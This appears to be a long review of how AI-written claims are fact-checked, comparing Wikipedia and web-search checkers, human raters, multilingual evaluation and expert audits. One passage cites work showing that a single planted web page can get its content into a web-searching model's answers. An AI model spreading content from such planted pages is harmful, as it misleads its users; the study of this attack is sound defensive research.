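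| A checker with the whole web | Supported, if the search finds it | Supported, if the search finds it |

Min and colleagues came across the memoir when they tested how much Wikipedia misses. They searched the whole web to check 30 claims about little-known people that the freelancers had marked as unsupported, and three were true. The freelancers marked about 27% of all claims in the data as unsupported (a figure calculated from the published shares). If 10% of those are true, then about three in every 100 claims are true but marked as unsupported because of gaps in Wikipedia.

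Checking against Wikipedia alone causes much more disagreement when a program reads only a single article. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, researchers checked claims in biographies by versions of a small Llama model against web search results, then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Passages from the article supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported, and factual precision fell by about 20 points. The untrained model had scored 35% with web results, so a 20-point drop would leave it at about 15%.

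Most of the claims lost by checking against Wikipedia alone were probably true. Two researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the web-based checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it also wrongly rejected many claims, even with ten search results for each.

The gap between three claims in 100 and 20 in 100 probably arose because the freelancers could follow links to a film's or newspaper's page, while the program had only passages from one article. The two tests also covered biographies written by different models, and 30 claims is a small sample.

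### Wikipedia first, then Google

Zhao and colleagues built a checker called BAFE in May 2025 to fix this weakness. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. A Llama model compares each claim with a Wikipedia page, much as FActScore's program does. If the page supports the claim, BAFE accepts it and stops.
3. For each remaining claim, GPT-4o mini rewrites the claim so that it makes sense alone, writes one Google query and judges the claim against the titles and snippets of the top five results.

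The test used 786 claims from 18 biographies by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama model. Three university students each judged every claim after 40 minutes of training and 50 practice claims, and they could use the whole internet. A claim passed if reliable sources strongly implied it, even if none stated it outright. All three gave the same verdict on 685 claims (87%), and Fleiss' kappa was 0.77. Their majority vote became the reference label.

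| Checker | Evidence | Agreement with the students | Claims judged differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's program | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | 236 |
| SAFE | Google snippets from up to five queries | 84.5% | 122 |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google query if needed | 89.3% | 84 |

BAFE disagreed with the students on 152 fewer claims than FActScore's program did, or 19% of the total. Better access may not account for all of that difference, because the Google step also brings a newer model and a rewritten claim. Some of the 152 may be claims like "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which can't be checked against any source without the film's name.

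Another comparison gives a lower figure. In the 2023 data, FActScore's programs were wrong on roughly 15% to 24% of claims when the reference labels came from people who also used only Wikipedia. The error rate was 30% when measured against the students' labels. The difference of 6 to 15 points is only a rough estimate of the effect of wider evidence, because the two comparisons used different biographies. Access to wider evidence therefore probably explains between a fifth and a half of the program's errors against the students.

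The test also favours BAFE a little. The students' instructions named Wikipedia and Google search results as examples of reliable sources, and BAFE uses exactly those two. FActScore's program checked only whether Wikipedia supports the claim, so scoring it against the whole web penalises it for verdicts that fit its own definition.

### Why Google alone did worse

SAFE could search the whole web too, with up to five queries per claim, but it disagreed with the students on 38 more claims than BAFE did. Zhao and colleagues think Wikipedia pages give more complete information than search snippets. Their example is the claim about Antonio Gasalla's plays, which could be settled from his Wikipedia page but not from SAFE's snippets. When a biography's subject has a Wikipedia page, the checker knows where to look. That probably matters as much as the length of the text, because longer extracts from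 the open web didn't help Wang and colleagues' checker.

The other problem is that repeated queries tend to return the same results, as SAFE's did in the *City of God* case. BAFE's single query found five different pages, and at least two of the snippets gave the correct number of Oscar nominations, four. The better result came from varied sources and page titles, not from checking Wikipedia first, because BAFE settled this claim in its Google step. BAFE also deletes Google's "Missing:" notes, which had cluttered the evidence on Gasalla.

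Zhao and colleagues support these explanations with two worked cases rather than an experiment that changes one feature at a time. The 38 claims also come from only 18 biographies, so a few unusual biographies could account for much of the gap.

BAFE has a cost that an agreement rate can hide. It gives each claim two chances to pass, and never rechecks a claim that passed in the Wikipedia step. If the two steps make their mistakes independently, then:

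share of unsupported claims passed = W + (1 − W) × G

share of supported claims rejected = w × g

W and G are the shares of unsupported claims that the Wikipedia and Google steps would each pass, and w and g are the shares of supported claims that each would reject. Here is an example with invented error rates:

| | Unsupported claims passed | Supported claims rejected | Accuracy if 90% of claims are supported | Accuracy if 50% are supported |
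|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia step alone | 15% | 40% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Google step alone | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Both steps, as in BAFE | 32% | 8% | 89.6% | 80% |

Adding the Wikipedia step raises accuracy by almost ten points when most claims are supported, but doesn't raise it when only half are. In both cases, the combined checker accepts more unsupported claims than checking with Google alone does. By BAFE's own estimate, more than 90% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies are supported, and GPT-4o wrote some of the 18 biographies. BAFE may do less well on a weaker model's answers, or on subjects where models make up more claims.

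### What the open web adds besides true claims

The open web also makes it easier to find text that seems to support a false claim. *FactReasoner* (2025) ran the same checkers on the same claims twice, once with up to three Wikipedia results per claim and once with up to five Google results. The table shows the share of claims that two of these checkers accepted. Both run on a Llama model, but one uses FActScore's simple prompt and the other uses a stricter prompt that lets the model leave a claim undecided.

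| Answers about | Simple prompt, Wikipedia | Simple prompt, Google | Strict prompt, Wikipedia | Strict prompt, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (ChatGPT's 2023 biographies) | 59% | 73% | 47% | 72% |
| History (questions from Reddit) | 69% | 82% | 25% | 71% |
| Objects (questions from LongFact) | 71% | 91% | 53% | 91% |

The choice of source matters more under the strict prompt, which rejects claims that the evidence doesn't cover or leaves them undecided. It also matters more outside biographies, because Wikipedia covers the details of history questions less well. Google supplied more results as well as different ones, so the choice of source may not explain the whole difference.

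Only the biographies have human labels, and the freelancers judged 62% of the claims supported. With Google, both checkers gave figures at least ten points higher. The researchers blame noisy web pages that seem to support claims when they don't. But the freelancers could use only Wikipedia, so a checker that accepts a true claim based on another site is marked wrong. If 10% of the claims the freelancers rejected were true, as in Min and colleagues' small check, the human figure would rise from 62% to about 66%. That would explain roughly four of the ten points and leave the rest to noise or other mistakes.

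The researchers' figures also show that errors grew with Google evidence for only some versions of their checker, although they write that the checkers' errors grew slightly. The average error per biography fell from 0.19 to 0.13 for the strict prompt and from 0.16 to 0.14 for the simple one. It rose from 0.11 to 0.16 for the main version of FactReasoner, which compares each claim with the pages found for every claim in the biography. Comparing a claim with more pages creates more chances of a false match, so noisy pages are more likely to cause errors in a checker that pools its evidence.

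People can also plant pages for web-searching models to find. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that a single planted page sometimes got its content into a model's answer on a topic with little reliable coverage.

A fixed source avoids much of this. People who check a claim against the same copy of Wikipedia can trace a disputed verdict to a passage and argue about what it means. Min and colleagues' program used a copy from April 2023, which does not change, while a search engine may return different results next week. Restricting the search to a list of vetted sites is a compromise between a fixed copy and an open search.

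Wikipedia has gaps and errors, though. One page gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) examined articles about notable people. They found that the body of the article didn't support about 20% of the claims in the introduction, and that the publicly available cited sources didn't support about 27% of the claims they examined in the body. Many of those claims may still be true, but a checker that accepts a claim because it is in Wikipedia is trusting an editor who may not have had a source for it.

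### How totals can agree when verdicts differ

A result in *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) seems to show that the choice of source doesn't matter. To score answers while training models, Huang and Chen replaced SAFE's Google searches with searches of a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia, split into 33 million passages. This saved money and gave them control over the evidence. For each claim, their checker ran at most two searches and kept the top three passages from each.

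In preliminary experiments, their checker's counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims per answer and 0.82 for unsupported ones, and they concluded that the change made very little difference to the results. Unlike FActScore's program, their checker could search all of Wikipedia, so it could have found the page on *The Devil's Advocate*.

But a correlation between counts doesn't measure agreement on claims. Suppose that two checkers judge three answers with 50, 100 and 150 claims:

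| Claims in the answer | Rejected with Google | Rejected with Wikipedia | Rejected by both | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 15 | 3 | 62% |
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 6 | 62% |
| 150 | 30 | 45 | 9 | 62% |

The checkers' counts have a correlation of 1.0 for both supported and unsupported claims because longer answers contain more of both. But the checkers give the same verdict on only 62% of claims, the rate expected by chance (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The Wikipedia version also gives every answer a factual precision of 70% instead of 80%.

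Answer length probably also raised Huang and Chen's correlations, since the average answer ranged from about 52 to 135 claims across the models they tested. The lower correlation for unsupported claims is also expected if the source matters, because a true claim missing from Wikipedia is counted as unsupported. A correlation of 0.82 means that SAFE's counts explain about two-thirds of the variation in theirs (0.82² ≈ 0.67). The real checkers surely agreed more often than the invented ones, but we can't tell from the published correlations how much more.

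Here too, an average can hide wrong verdicts. Someone who wants to rank models can probably use either source, if the gaps in Wikipedia affect all the models about equally. But the ranking can also change, as the order of the training methods did in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* when the source switched from the web to the Wikipedia article. Huang and Chen also used individual verdicts in training. They counted a sentence as good only if every claim in it passed, so a single true claim missing from the 2021 copy of Wikipedia was enough to mark the whole sentence as bad.

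### Better judgement or better access?

SAFE and the freelancers disagreed on 28% of claims. SAFE was right in 76% of the disagreements that the DeepMind team examined, so it was right and the freelancers wrong on about 21% of all claims. If Min and colleagues' check is representative, true claims missing from Wikipedia make up about 3% of all claims. Even if SAFE accepted every one of them, Wikipedia's gaps would explain only roughly one in eight of the claims that SAFE got right and the freelancers got wrong.

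With three true claims in a sample of 30, the real share of true claims among the freelancers' rejections could plausibly be as high as 27%. In that case, Wikipedia's gaps would explain about a third of SAFE's wins. A share that high is believable because Min and colleagues sometimes treated an omission from Wikipedia as proof of an error. They did so for seven of the 30 Perplexity claims they reviewed, including one that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. Wikipedia doesn't mention any donations, but Perplexity searches the web and could have found them on another page.

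So most of SAFE's advantage probably doesn't come from the rule that restricted the freelancers to Wikipedia. In many cases they may not have used all the access they had. When Min and colleagues examined raters' mistakes, the evidence was typically on a page other than the subject's own. One rater missed that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, which appears in a table on the England team's page. Raters who read only the subject's page will make the same mistake, which could also explain why pairs of freelancers agreed on 91% of claims even though so many of their verdicts were wrong.

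People can miss evidence even when they can search the whole web. Some of the students in Zhao and colleagues' study missed that Gasalla had won a Konex Award, an Argentine prize, because his Wikipedia page doesn't say so explicitly and finding it takes a targeted search. A program runs its searches for every claim, while a tired or badly paid person may skip some. This advantage comes more from searching consistently than from judging evidence better.

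The DeepMind study of Gemini's sentences supports the same conclusion. Its raters could search the whole web, and the checker still outperformed them, though its lead over experienced raters was less than half its lead over new ones. The study used a different checker and different material from the SAFE test, so the comparison is rough.

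## Do the findings hold for obscure subjects and for languages other than English?

Searching helps consistently only when relevant sources exist. Most comparisons of human and automated checkers have used English text, often about people with their own Wikipedia pages. For a provincial politician, or in a language with few web pages, both kinds of checker often find nothing and have to decide how to judge the claim without evidence.

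### When nothing turns up

If a film star had won an Oscar, some page would almost certainly mention it, so an empty search is good evidence that the claim is false. For someone with a three-line entry, it is weak evidence. Suppose that a share f of claims is false, that sources never confirm a false claim, and that they cover a share c of the true ones. Then:

measured factual precision = (1 − f) × c

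chance that an unconfirmed claim is false = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − c))

| Invented example | Famous person | Obscure person |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are false (f) | 20% | 20% |
| True claims that the sources cover (c) | 95% | 30% |
| Measured factual precision | 76% | 24% |
| Unconfirmed claims that are really false | 83% | 26% |

The answers about the two people are equally accurate, but the score falls by 52 points, whether a person or a program checks them.

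Real scores show drops of this size. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. Most of that drop probably came from ChatGPT's errors rather than from true claims that thin sources failed to support. If 10% of the rejected claims were true, as in the team's small web check, the 16% would rise to about 24%. Even if 27% were true, the highest plausible share, it would rise only to 39%. Perplexity's score also fell, by half, although it could search. Thin sources may explain more of that drop, since Perplexity could find true facts on sites that the raters' rules excluded.

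A checker with only two verdicts counts claims that lack evidence as errors. For *LLMpedia*, GPT-5 mini wrote about a million encyclopaedia articles from memory. On subjects with a Wikipedia page, the automatic judge marked 68.4% of claims as supported, 30.5% as lacking evidence and only 1.2% as refuted. With two verdicts, the reported error rate would have been almost 32%. Some of the 30.5% must be false too, but nobody knows how many.

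Even the judge's refutations may be wrong. One person reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, and counted only 24 refuted claims in total, so the reviewer disagreed with at least nine of the 33 refutations.

People also struggle with the middle category. In *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual set of claims that researchers labelled with GPT models and partly by hand, the "neutral" label caused most disagreements between annotators. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025), a study of 1,337 claims from machine-written news, checkers that could retrieve evidence handled nearly 70%. Much of the difficulty with the rest came from rare claims with little evidence.

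### Two people with one name

A search for an obscure person may also bring up somebody else, as probably happened when three raters disagreed about Jessica Barboza's birthplace. The answer itself can also mix people up, as with the two Dick Hanleys. Another model-written biography, of John Hemming, begins with the British explorer, then gives him a school and a physics degree that belong to two other men of that name. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

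D-FActScore, the stricter score that Chiang and Lee proposed, gives the same biography 71%:

D-FActScore = claims supported by the page of the person they seem to describe / all claims

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). Their raters and a program based on GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT scored the same 300 biographies of these people, 100 written by each of three models.

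| Biographies by | FActScore, raters | D-FActScore, raters | FActScore, program | D-FActScore, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Tulu | 91.9% | 83.2% | 95.8% | 88.5% |
| Llama | 94.8% | 78.4% | 95.3% | 86.4% |

Mixing people up lowered Llama's score by 16 points according to the raters, but by only nine according to the program. Llama also drops from second place to third under the stricter score, though the raters agreed so poorly on these texts that a gap of three to five points between models may not mean much.

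Wikipedia makes it easy to tell apart people who share a name because it gives each person a page. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which profile, homepage and list of publications belong to the same person, a problem that Chiang and Lee left for later work. The checker can't assume that the answer is about the most famous namesake, because when a model wrote about just one of several possible people, it chose the one with the most page views only 45% to 55% of the time. A program like SAFE, which judges each claim separately, can't detect when an answer confuses people who share a name.

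### 1,913 claims in Japanese

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, took unusual care to separate false claims from unsettled ones. Their test set, JSFactCheckBench, is built from 85 questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media, such as whether it costs money to call an ambulance in Japan. Two models, drawn at random from eleven, answered each question. A small Llama model split the 170 answers into 1,913 claims.

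For each claim, a program ran a search and kept up to ten pages from a list of 1,397 vetted web domains. The list covers government bodies, universities, companies, news organisations and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. It leaves out two fact-checking sites because their articles might have revealed the verdicts. Three annotators from a professional company judged every claim from the same pages. Each spent about three minutes per claim, compared with 9 to 14 seconds for Chiang and Lee's raters, and the three verdicts together cost about $7.50. Unless a claim named a date, they judged whether it was true on the day of the search. The date matters because the answers to 46% of the questions can change.

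The annotators also marked whether each claim answered the question directly, added a side remark or was irrelevant.

| Verdict | Direct answers | Side remarks | Irrelevant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 250 | 625 | 54 | 929 (48.6%) |
| Refuted | 70 | 172 | 8 | 250 (13.1%) |
| Not enough evidence | 140 | 345 | 74 | 559 (29.2%) |
| Impossible to check, such as opinions | 23 | 108 | 44 | 175 (9.1%) |

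Leaving out the uncheckable claims, factual precision is 53% if claims with missing evidence count as wrong and 79% if only settled claims count. The annotators usually had several pages to read, but the pages didn't contain enough evidence to settle the claim. Only two claims had no page at all.

The rules for combining verdicts also affect the 29%. If only one of the three annotators found evidence, that annotator's verdict stood. This is sensible because one good passage is enough, but a majority vote would have left at least as many claims unsettled. Some negative claims could even pass without direct evidence. For example, the claim that Japan's weather agency had *not* announced something passed if none of the pages contained such an announcement.

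To check the labels, two more people relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of them. These two received the passage the first annotators had relied on, so the check can't show whether the first annotators overlooked a better page.

Niwa and colleagues then tested four fairly small Japanese open models and two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. This table shows their accuracy when they received the page the annotators had based their verdict on.

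| Model | All claims | Direct answers | Side remarks | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 61.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 78.5% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% |

Answering "supported" every time would score 53%. All six models did worse on direct answers than on side remarks, by 4 to 12 points, though the gap is statistically significant for only Llama-3.1-Swallow, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Sonnet 5. The mix of verdicts is almost the same in both groups, so it can't explain the gap. Perhaps direct answers are harder because the questions come from misinformation and the misleading material is concentrated in the direct answers. Sonnet 5 has the best overall accuracy but the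 worst of the top four models on direct answers, which are presumably what the person asking cares about most.

A second set of results comes from varying what the models could read. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, so the rare "refuted" counts as much as the common "supported". Every model also received the date.

| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | Its page | Up to ten pages | Ten pages, question and full answer |
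|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.418 | 0.684 | 0.582 | 0.521 | 0.353 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.489 | 0.745 | 0.664 | 0.584 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.437 | 0.666 | 0.654 | 0.622 | 0.386 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.474 | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.618 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.557 | 0.776 | 0.716 | 0.705 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.593 | 0.761 | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.691 |

When given the deciding passage, the small models perform nearly as well as the commercial ones. They fall further behind when they have to find the passage themselves, and they perform far worse when they are also given the question and the full answer. With the deciding passage and this extra context, LLM-jp-4 labelled 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, although it was instructed to judge only the claim. It seems to have treated the answer as evidence for the claims in it.

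These results don't show whether people or programs are better fact-checkers, because the study uses the annotators' verdicts as the reference labels and so can't measure the annotators' own errors. The models also never ran a search.

### Native speakers and a program in three languages

Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) came closest to comparing human and model fact-checkers outside English, in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*. They hired two native speakers each for Spanish, Arabic and Bengali to check biographies by GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro, following Min and colleagues' guidelines. Agreement between the two raters was good, with a kappa of 0.73 to 0.80.

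For 32 biography subjects per language, the raters judged each claim more than once, using different sources. The verdicts they reached using the whole internet became the reference labels. The program used Gemini Pro as its judge. In the table, the first number in each cell is accuracy on Gemini's biographies and the second is accuracy on GPT-4's. The last row is calculated from the raters' labels.

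| Checker | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 8 passages from a Wikipedia page | 74.3 / 74.0 | 77.9 / 78.3 | 60.6 / 55.1 |
| Program, 20 passages | 77.3 / 78.5 | 79.9 / 81.1 | 69.1 / 65.7 |
| Program, passages and notes by GPT-4 | 84.6 / 91.9 | 83.6 / 84.6 | 74.8 / 71.1 |
| Program, Google | 83.2 / 89.9 | 80.3 / 86.3 | 86.8 / 87.8 |
| Raters, one Wikipedia page | 91.9 / 90.1 | 90.8 / 89.7 | 74.1 / 62.7 |
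| Accepting every claim | 82.9 / 97.3 | 69.2 / 90.5 | 82.0 / 97.5 |

In Spanish and Arabic, raters with one Wikipedia page did better than the program with Google, though in one case by only 0.2 points. In Bengali, the program with Google beat the raters by 13 and 25 points.

The raters' row mostly measures gaps in Wikipedia, so it doesn't show that people are better than programs in Spanish and worse in Bengali. The row compares the raters with themselves, so if they misread a claim the same way twice, their judgment counts as correct. On GPT-4's Bengali biographies, the raters accepted 61.2% of claims with Wikipedia and 97.5% with the internet, a difference of 36.3 points. Their error rate with Wikipedia was 37.3%, so almost every error was on a claim that Wikipedia didn't cover.

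In the last row, GPT-4's biographies contained so few unsupported claims that accepting every claim scored better than any checker in all three languages. The checkers' scores there mostly reflect how many supported claims they wrongly rejected, so Gemini's biographies are a better test of whether a checker catches unsupported ones.

When the program checked Gemini's Bengali biographies against Google instead of 8 Wikipedia passages, it wrongly rejected 12% of supported claims, down from 47%, but passed 19% of unsupported claims, up from 3%. In Spanish, wrong rejections fell less, from 27% to 11%, and false passes rose more, from 18% to 45%. Searching the open web is worthwhile where Wikipedia has little coverage, but where it has more, the drop in wrong rejections may not justify the rise in false passes.

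Nobody seems to have repeated DeepMind's adjudication with native speakers of these languages, so it is unknown whether, in Bengali or Japanese, crowd workers or search-augmented models would more often be right when they disagree, if both could search the whole web.

### What goes wrong outside English

Many of the problems come from sources that contain too little information. The Bengali Wikipedia gave lower accuracy than the English one even for people from the region. The Spanish and Arabic editions were better than the English one for locally famous people but worse for less known international figures. Vu and colleagues also examined 180 cases where GPT-4, as judge, disagreed with native raters who used Wikipedia. In 100 of them, GPT-4 had accepted a claim that the page didn't support but other sources did, and 40 of those 100 were in Bengali. These counted as GPT-4 errors under the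 rules, but its verdicts would have been more useful to someone who wanted to know whether the claims were true.

The length of a Wikipedia article is a fair guide to how well it will serve for checking facts. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that the error in an automatic score grew steadily as the article got shorter. Pooling the articles from eight non-English editions brought the error close to zero, while pooling only the Asian ones left it at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

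Even when a good page exists, the program may not find the right part of it. Vu and colleagues translated Min and colleagues' data and measured how often a multilingual search tool's top five passages included the one that the original English tool ranked first. They did for 86% of claims in English, 81% in Arabic and 52% in Bengali. That fits the table above, where going from 8 to 20 passages helped most in Bengali. *AfrIFact* (2026), which tests fact-checking in ten African languages and English, reports that even the best tools for matching texts by meaning can't reliably find documents written in a different language from the claim.

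Models also handle some languages less well. When GPT-3.5 split sentences into claims, it made 0.25 errors per sentence in Spanish and 0.58 in Bengali. Some of the Bengali errors were claims that weren't in the text, which would have counted for or against the biography. GPT-4 made far fewer errors, but still almost twice as many in Bengali (0.14) as in Spanish (0.08).

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested the same true and false statements in eight languages. Their method scores a statement by the probability a language model assigns to it, without searching. A true statement outscored a false one 78% of the time in English, 60% in Thai and 58% in Hindi, compared with 50% for guessing. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) likewise found that five language models were weaker at fact-checking in underrepresented languages.

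### Does English help?

Translating everything into English before checking it looks like an easy fix. Shafayat and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, because Google Translate changed people's gender partway through a text. To test their checker, they ran it on Min and colleagues' labelled biographies, translated into eight languages. Its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.80 to 0.84, about the same as in English (0.84).

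This test was easy because the biographies were originally written in English, with the mistakes a model makes in English, and their subjects had English Wikipedia pages. A biography that a model writes in Bengali about a Bengali politician may contain quite different mistakes, and English Wikipedia may have nothing to check them against.

Vu and colleagues started from biographies written in the three languages. Translation made weaker judges such as GPT-3.5 more accurate in Arabic and Bengali, but it made GPT-4 less accurate on Gemini's biographies in all three languages. Translation apparently hurts a good multilingual model's accuracy more than it helps.

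Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested two small models on 190 claims per language that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The models received the fact-checkers' article on each claim with the verdict removed, so they didn't have to search.

| Model | English | Greek | Greek, translated | Romanian | Romanian, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
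| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0% | 24.7% | 64.2% | 17.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 46.8% | 51.1% | 34.2% | 42.6% |

Translation recovered much of Llama's loss and less of Qwen's. Shah counted a verdict as right only if it was "refuted", so a program that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The figures may partly reflect that the models reject claims more readily in English. The claims also came from public debate rather than from a model's answers, and no paid raters took part.

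Searching in English is a separate choice from judging in English. An English search would probably help with Bengali, because the English Wikipedia gave more accurate results than the Bengali one, even for local people. Its results were still less accurate for local people than for international figures, and it can't supply facts that only a local newspaper reported. Pooling Wikipedia editions brought the error close to zero, which suggests searching in both languages, but none of these studies compared searching the open web in both languages with searching it in one.

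## Are domain experts a better standard than crowd workers?

Language models now write about gene mutations, construction scheduling and drug doses, and an ordinary rater may not understand claims on such subjects or the evidence for them. Domain experts seem to check more carefully than anonymous crowd workers, but they miss many errors when they work alone. They do much better when a program gives them evidence to accept or reject.

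Few studies compare the two groups directly. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 400 short texts agreed with a source text, with three workers per text. They gave the same verdict 60.5% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07, barely better than chance. Two experts judged 222 texts whose existing labels language models had contradicted, so their texts were probably harder. The experts agreed on 75.7% at first and on 93.2% after discussing their disagreements.

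Those experts were two of the paper's authors, though, and both the experts and the crowd workers had the source text. Nobody needed to know the subject, so the gap probably comes from care and familiarity with the task. The crowd workers were also near the bottom of the range for such workers, because the researchers had asked for little more than a good record on the platform.

Studies differ in whom they count as an expert. For *ExpertQA*, a set of specialist questions with answers written by language models, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) accepted anyone on Prolific with formal education in a field and three years' work in it. Huang and colleagues wanted published researchers who were still PhD students, because in their pilot work professors often paid less attention to fine detail.

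### 143 claims with known answers

In Huang and colleagues' study, each specialist wrote six research questions in their own field, such as public health or control theory. Three deep-research systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, answered them. Each specialist then chose the three reports they felt best able to check, one from each system. The test had 15 reports, which implies five specialists.

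The specialists checked about 40 sentences per report. The sampling favoured sentences that mattered to the report's argument and sentences that an automatic checker doubted. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known verdicts among these sentences. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that full pay depended on passing them.

Of the 143 claims, 23 were true and narrow enough to confirm from the cited source. The other 120 were real sentences from the reports with an error added:

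- One sentence credited a finding about antibiotic resistance genes to Guo's team and another to Forsberg's. The altered version swapped the two names.
- A report put resistance genes at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells in typical soils affected by people. The altered version has one per 300.
- A study of Duolingo learners found that persistence was among the factors linked to better listening scores. In the altered version it is the primary factor, with little influence from motivation or age.

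Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%). Marking every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were wrong. The specialists' mistakes were mainly missed errors. Only 23 claims were true, so at most 23 of the 56 mistakes were rejections of true claims. The specialists therefore missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors and caught between 53% and 73%.

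The specialists' accuracy would look much better on an ordinary report. About 27% of the sampled claims without a planted error were unsupported. If natural errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, a specialist who accepted every true claim and caught only 53% of the errors would judge 87% of these claims correctly (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.53).

Still, the specialists missed a quarter to a half of the errors in their own fields, a poor result for a final judge, and they had reported high confidence in their verdicts. One difficulty is that checking a swapped attribution means opening both papers. In the pilot, attention faded over long sessions, and a small mismatch of expertise also hurt performance. A researcher who trained language models by reinforcement learning was slower and less reliable on a report about retrieval, a neighbouring topic. When a second person from slightly outside the field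 joined in, they often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

No crowd workers took this test, so it can't show how much better or worse they would have done.

### Experts as auditors

Huang and colleagues then gave the same specialists a different job, which they call Audit-then-Score:

1. The specialists' own verdicts become the first version of the labels.
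2. A program checks the same claims. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its verdict with reasons and evidence.
3. The specialist compares this case with the reasons for the current label and accepts the change only if the program's case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the labels, and a stronger program challenges that.

The specialists didn't know how good each program was, and their instructions warned them that both the programs and their own earlier verdicts contained mistakes.

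| Round | Program that challenged the labels | Claims needing expert work | Accuracy on the 143 known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, a general search agent, with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, the team's own agent, with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

Because the answers were known, it is possible to follow each claim through the first round. The counts here come from the published percentages.

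| Specialist alone | Program | Specialist after the audit | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |

The program alone was right on 104 claims (73%). On 63 claims, either the program or the specialist was right, but not both, and after the audit the specialists chose the correct answer on 51 of them (81%). They did about equally well at accepting good corrections (32 of 40) and rejecting bad ones (19 of 23). If they had accepted every proposal, they would have scored 73% instead of 80%.

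The audit covered only disagreements, so it missed the 16 claims that both the specialists and the program got wrong. They agreed on 80 claims, so a fifth of their shared verdicts were mistaken. The comparison of SAFE with the freelancers lacks this error rate. The rate is probably lower for biographies than for altered sentences in research reports, but a fifth is far from zero. Better programs later exposed some of these errors, and by the end only 13 of the 143 labels were wrong.

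The experiment had no control group of specialists who rechecked claims without help. When specialists returned to a disputed claim, they knew it had been challenged, and some saw the same claim several times. A second look alone might have caught some of what they had missed.

Huang and colleagues also tested how much of the auditing is necessary. When they replayed the three rounds with a random quarter of the disputes audited, accuracy reached 76.2%. With three-quarters audited, it reached 89.5%, close to the full result. Also requiring a second program to approve each change altered the final result by one claim. When programs did all the auditing, each pairing did better than the audited program had done alone. A human auditor may therefore add less than the 30-point rise suggests, and much of the gain may come from comparing two sets of evidence.

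### Why snippets fail on research claims

The audited labels became a benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, whose test set has 621 claims. Huang and colleagues ran the older checkers on it with GPT-4.1 so that an outdated model wouldn't put them at a disadvantage. The table's last column and bottom row are calculated from the published scores.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims passed |
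|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% | about 23% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | about 20% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 42% | about 41% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | about 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | about 24% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | about 20% |
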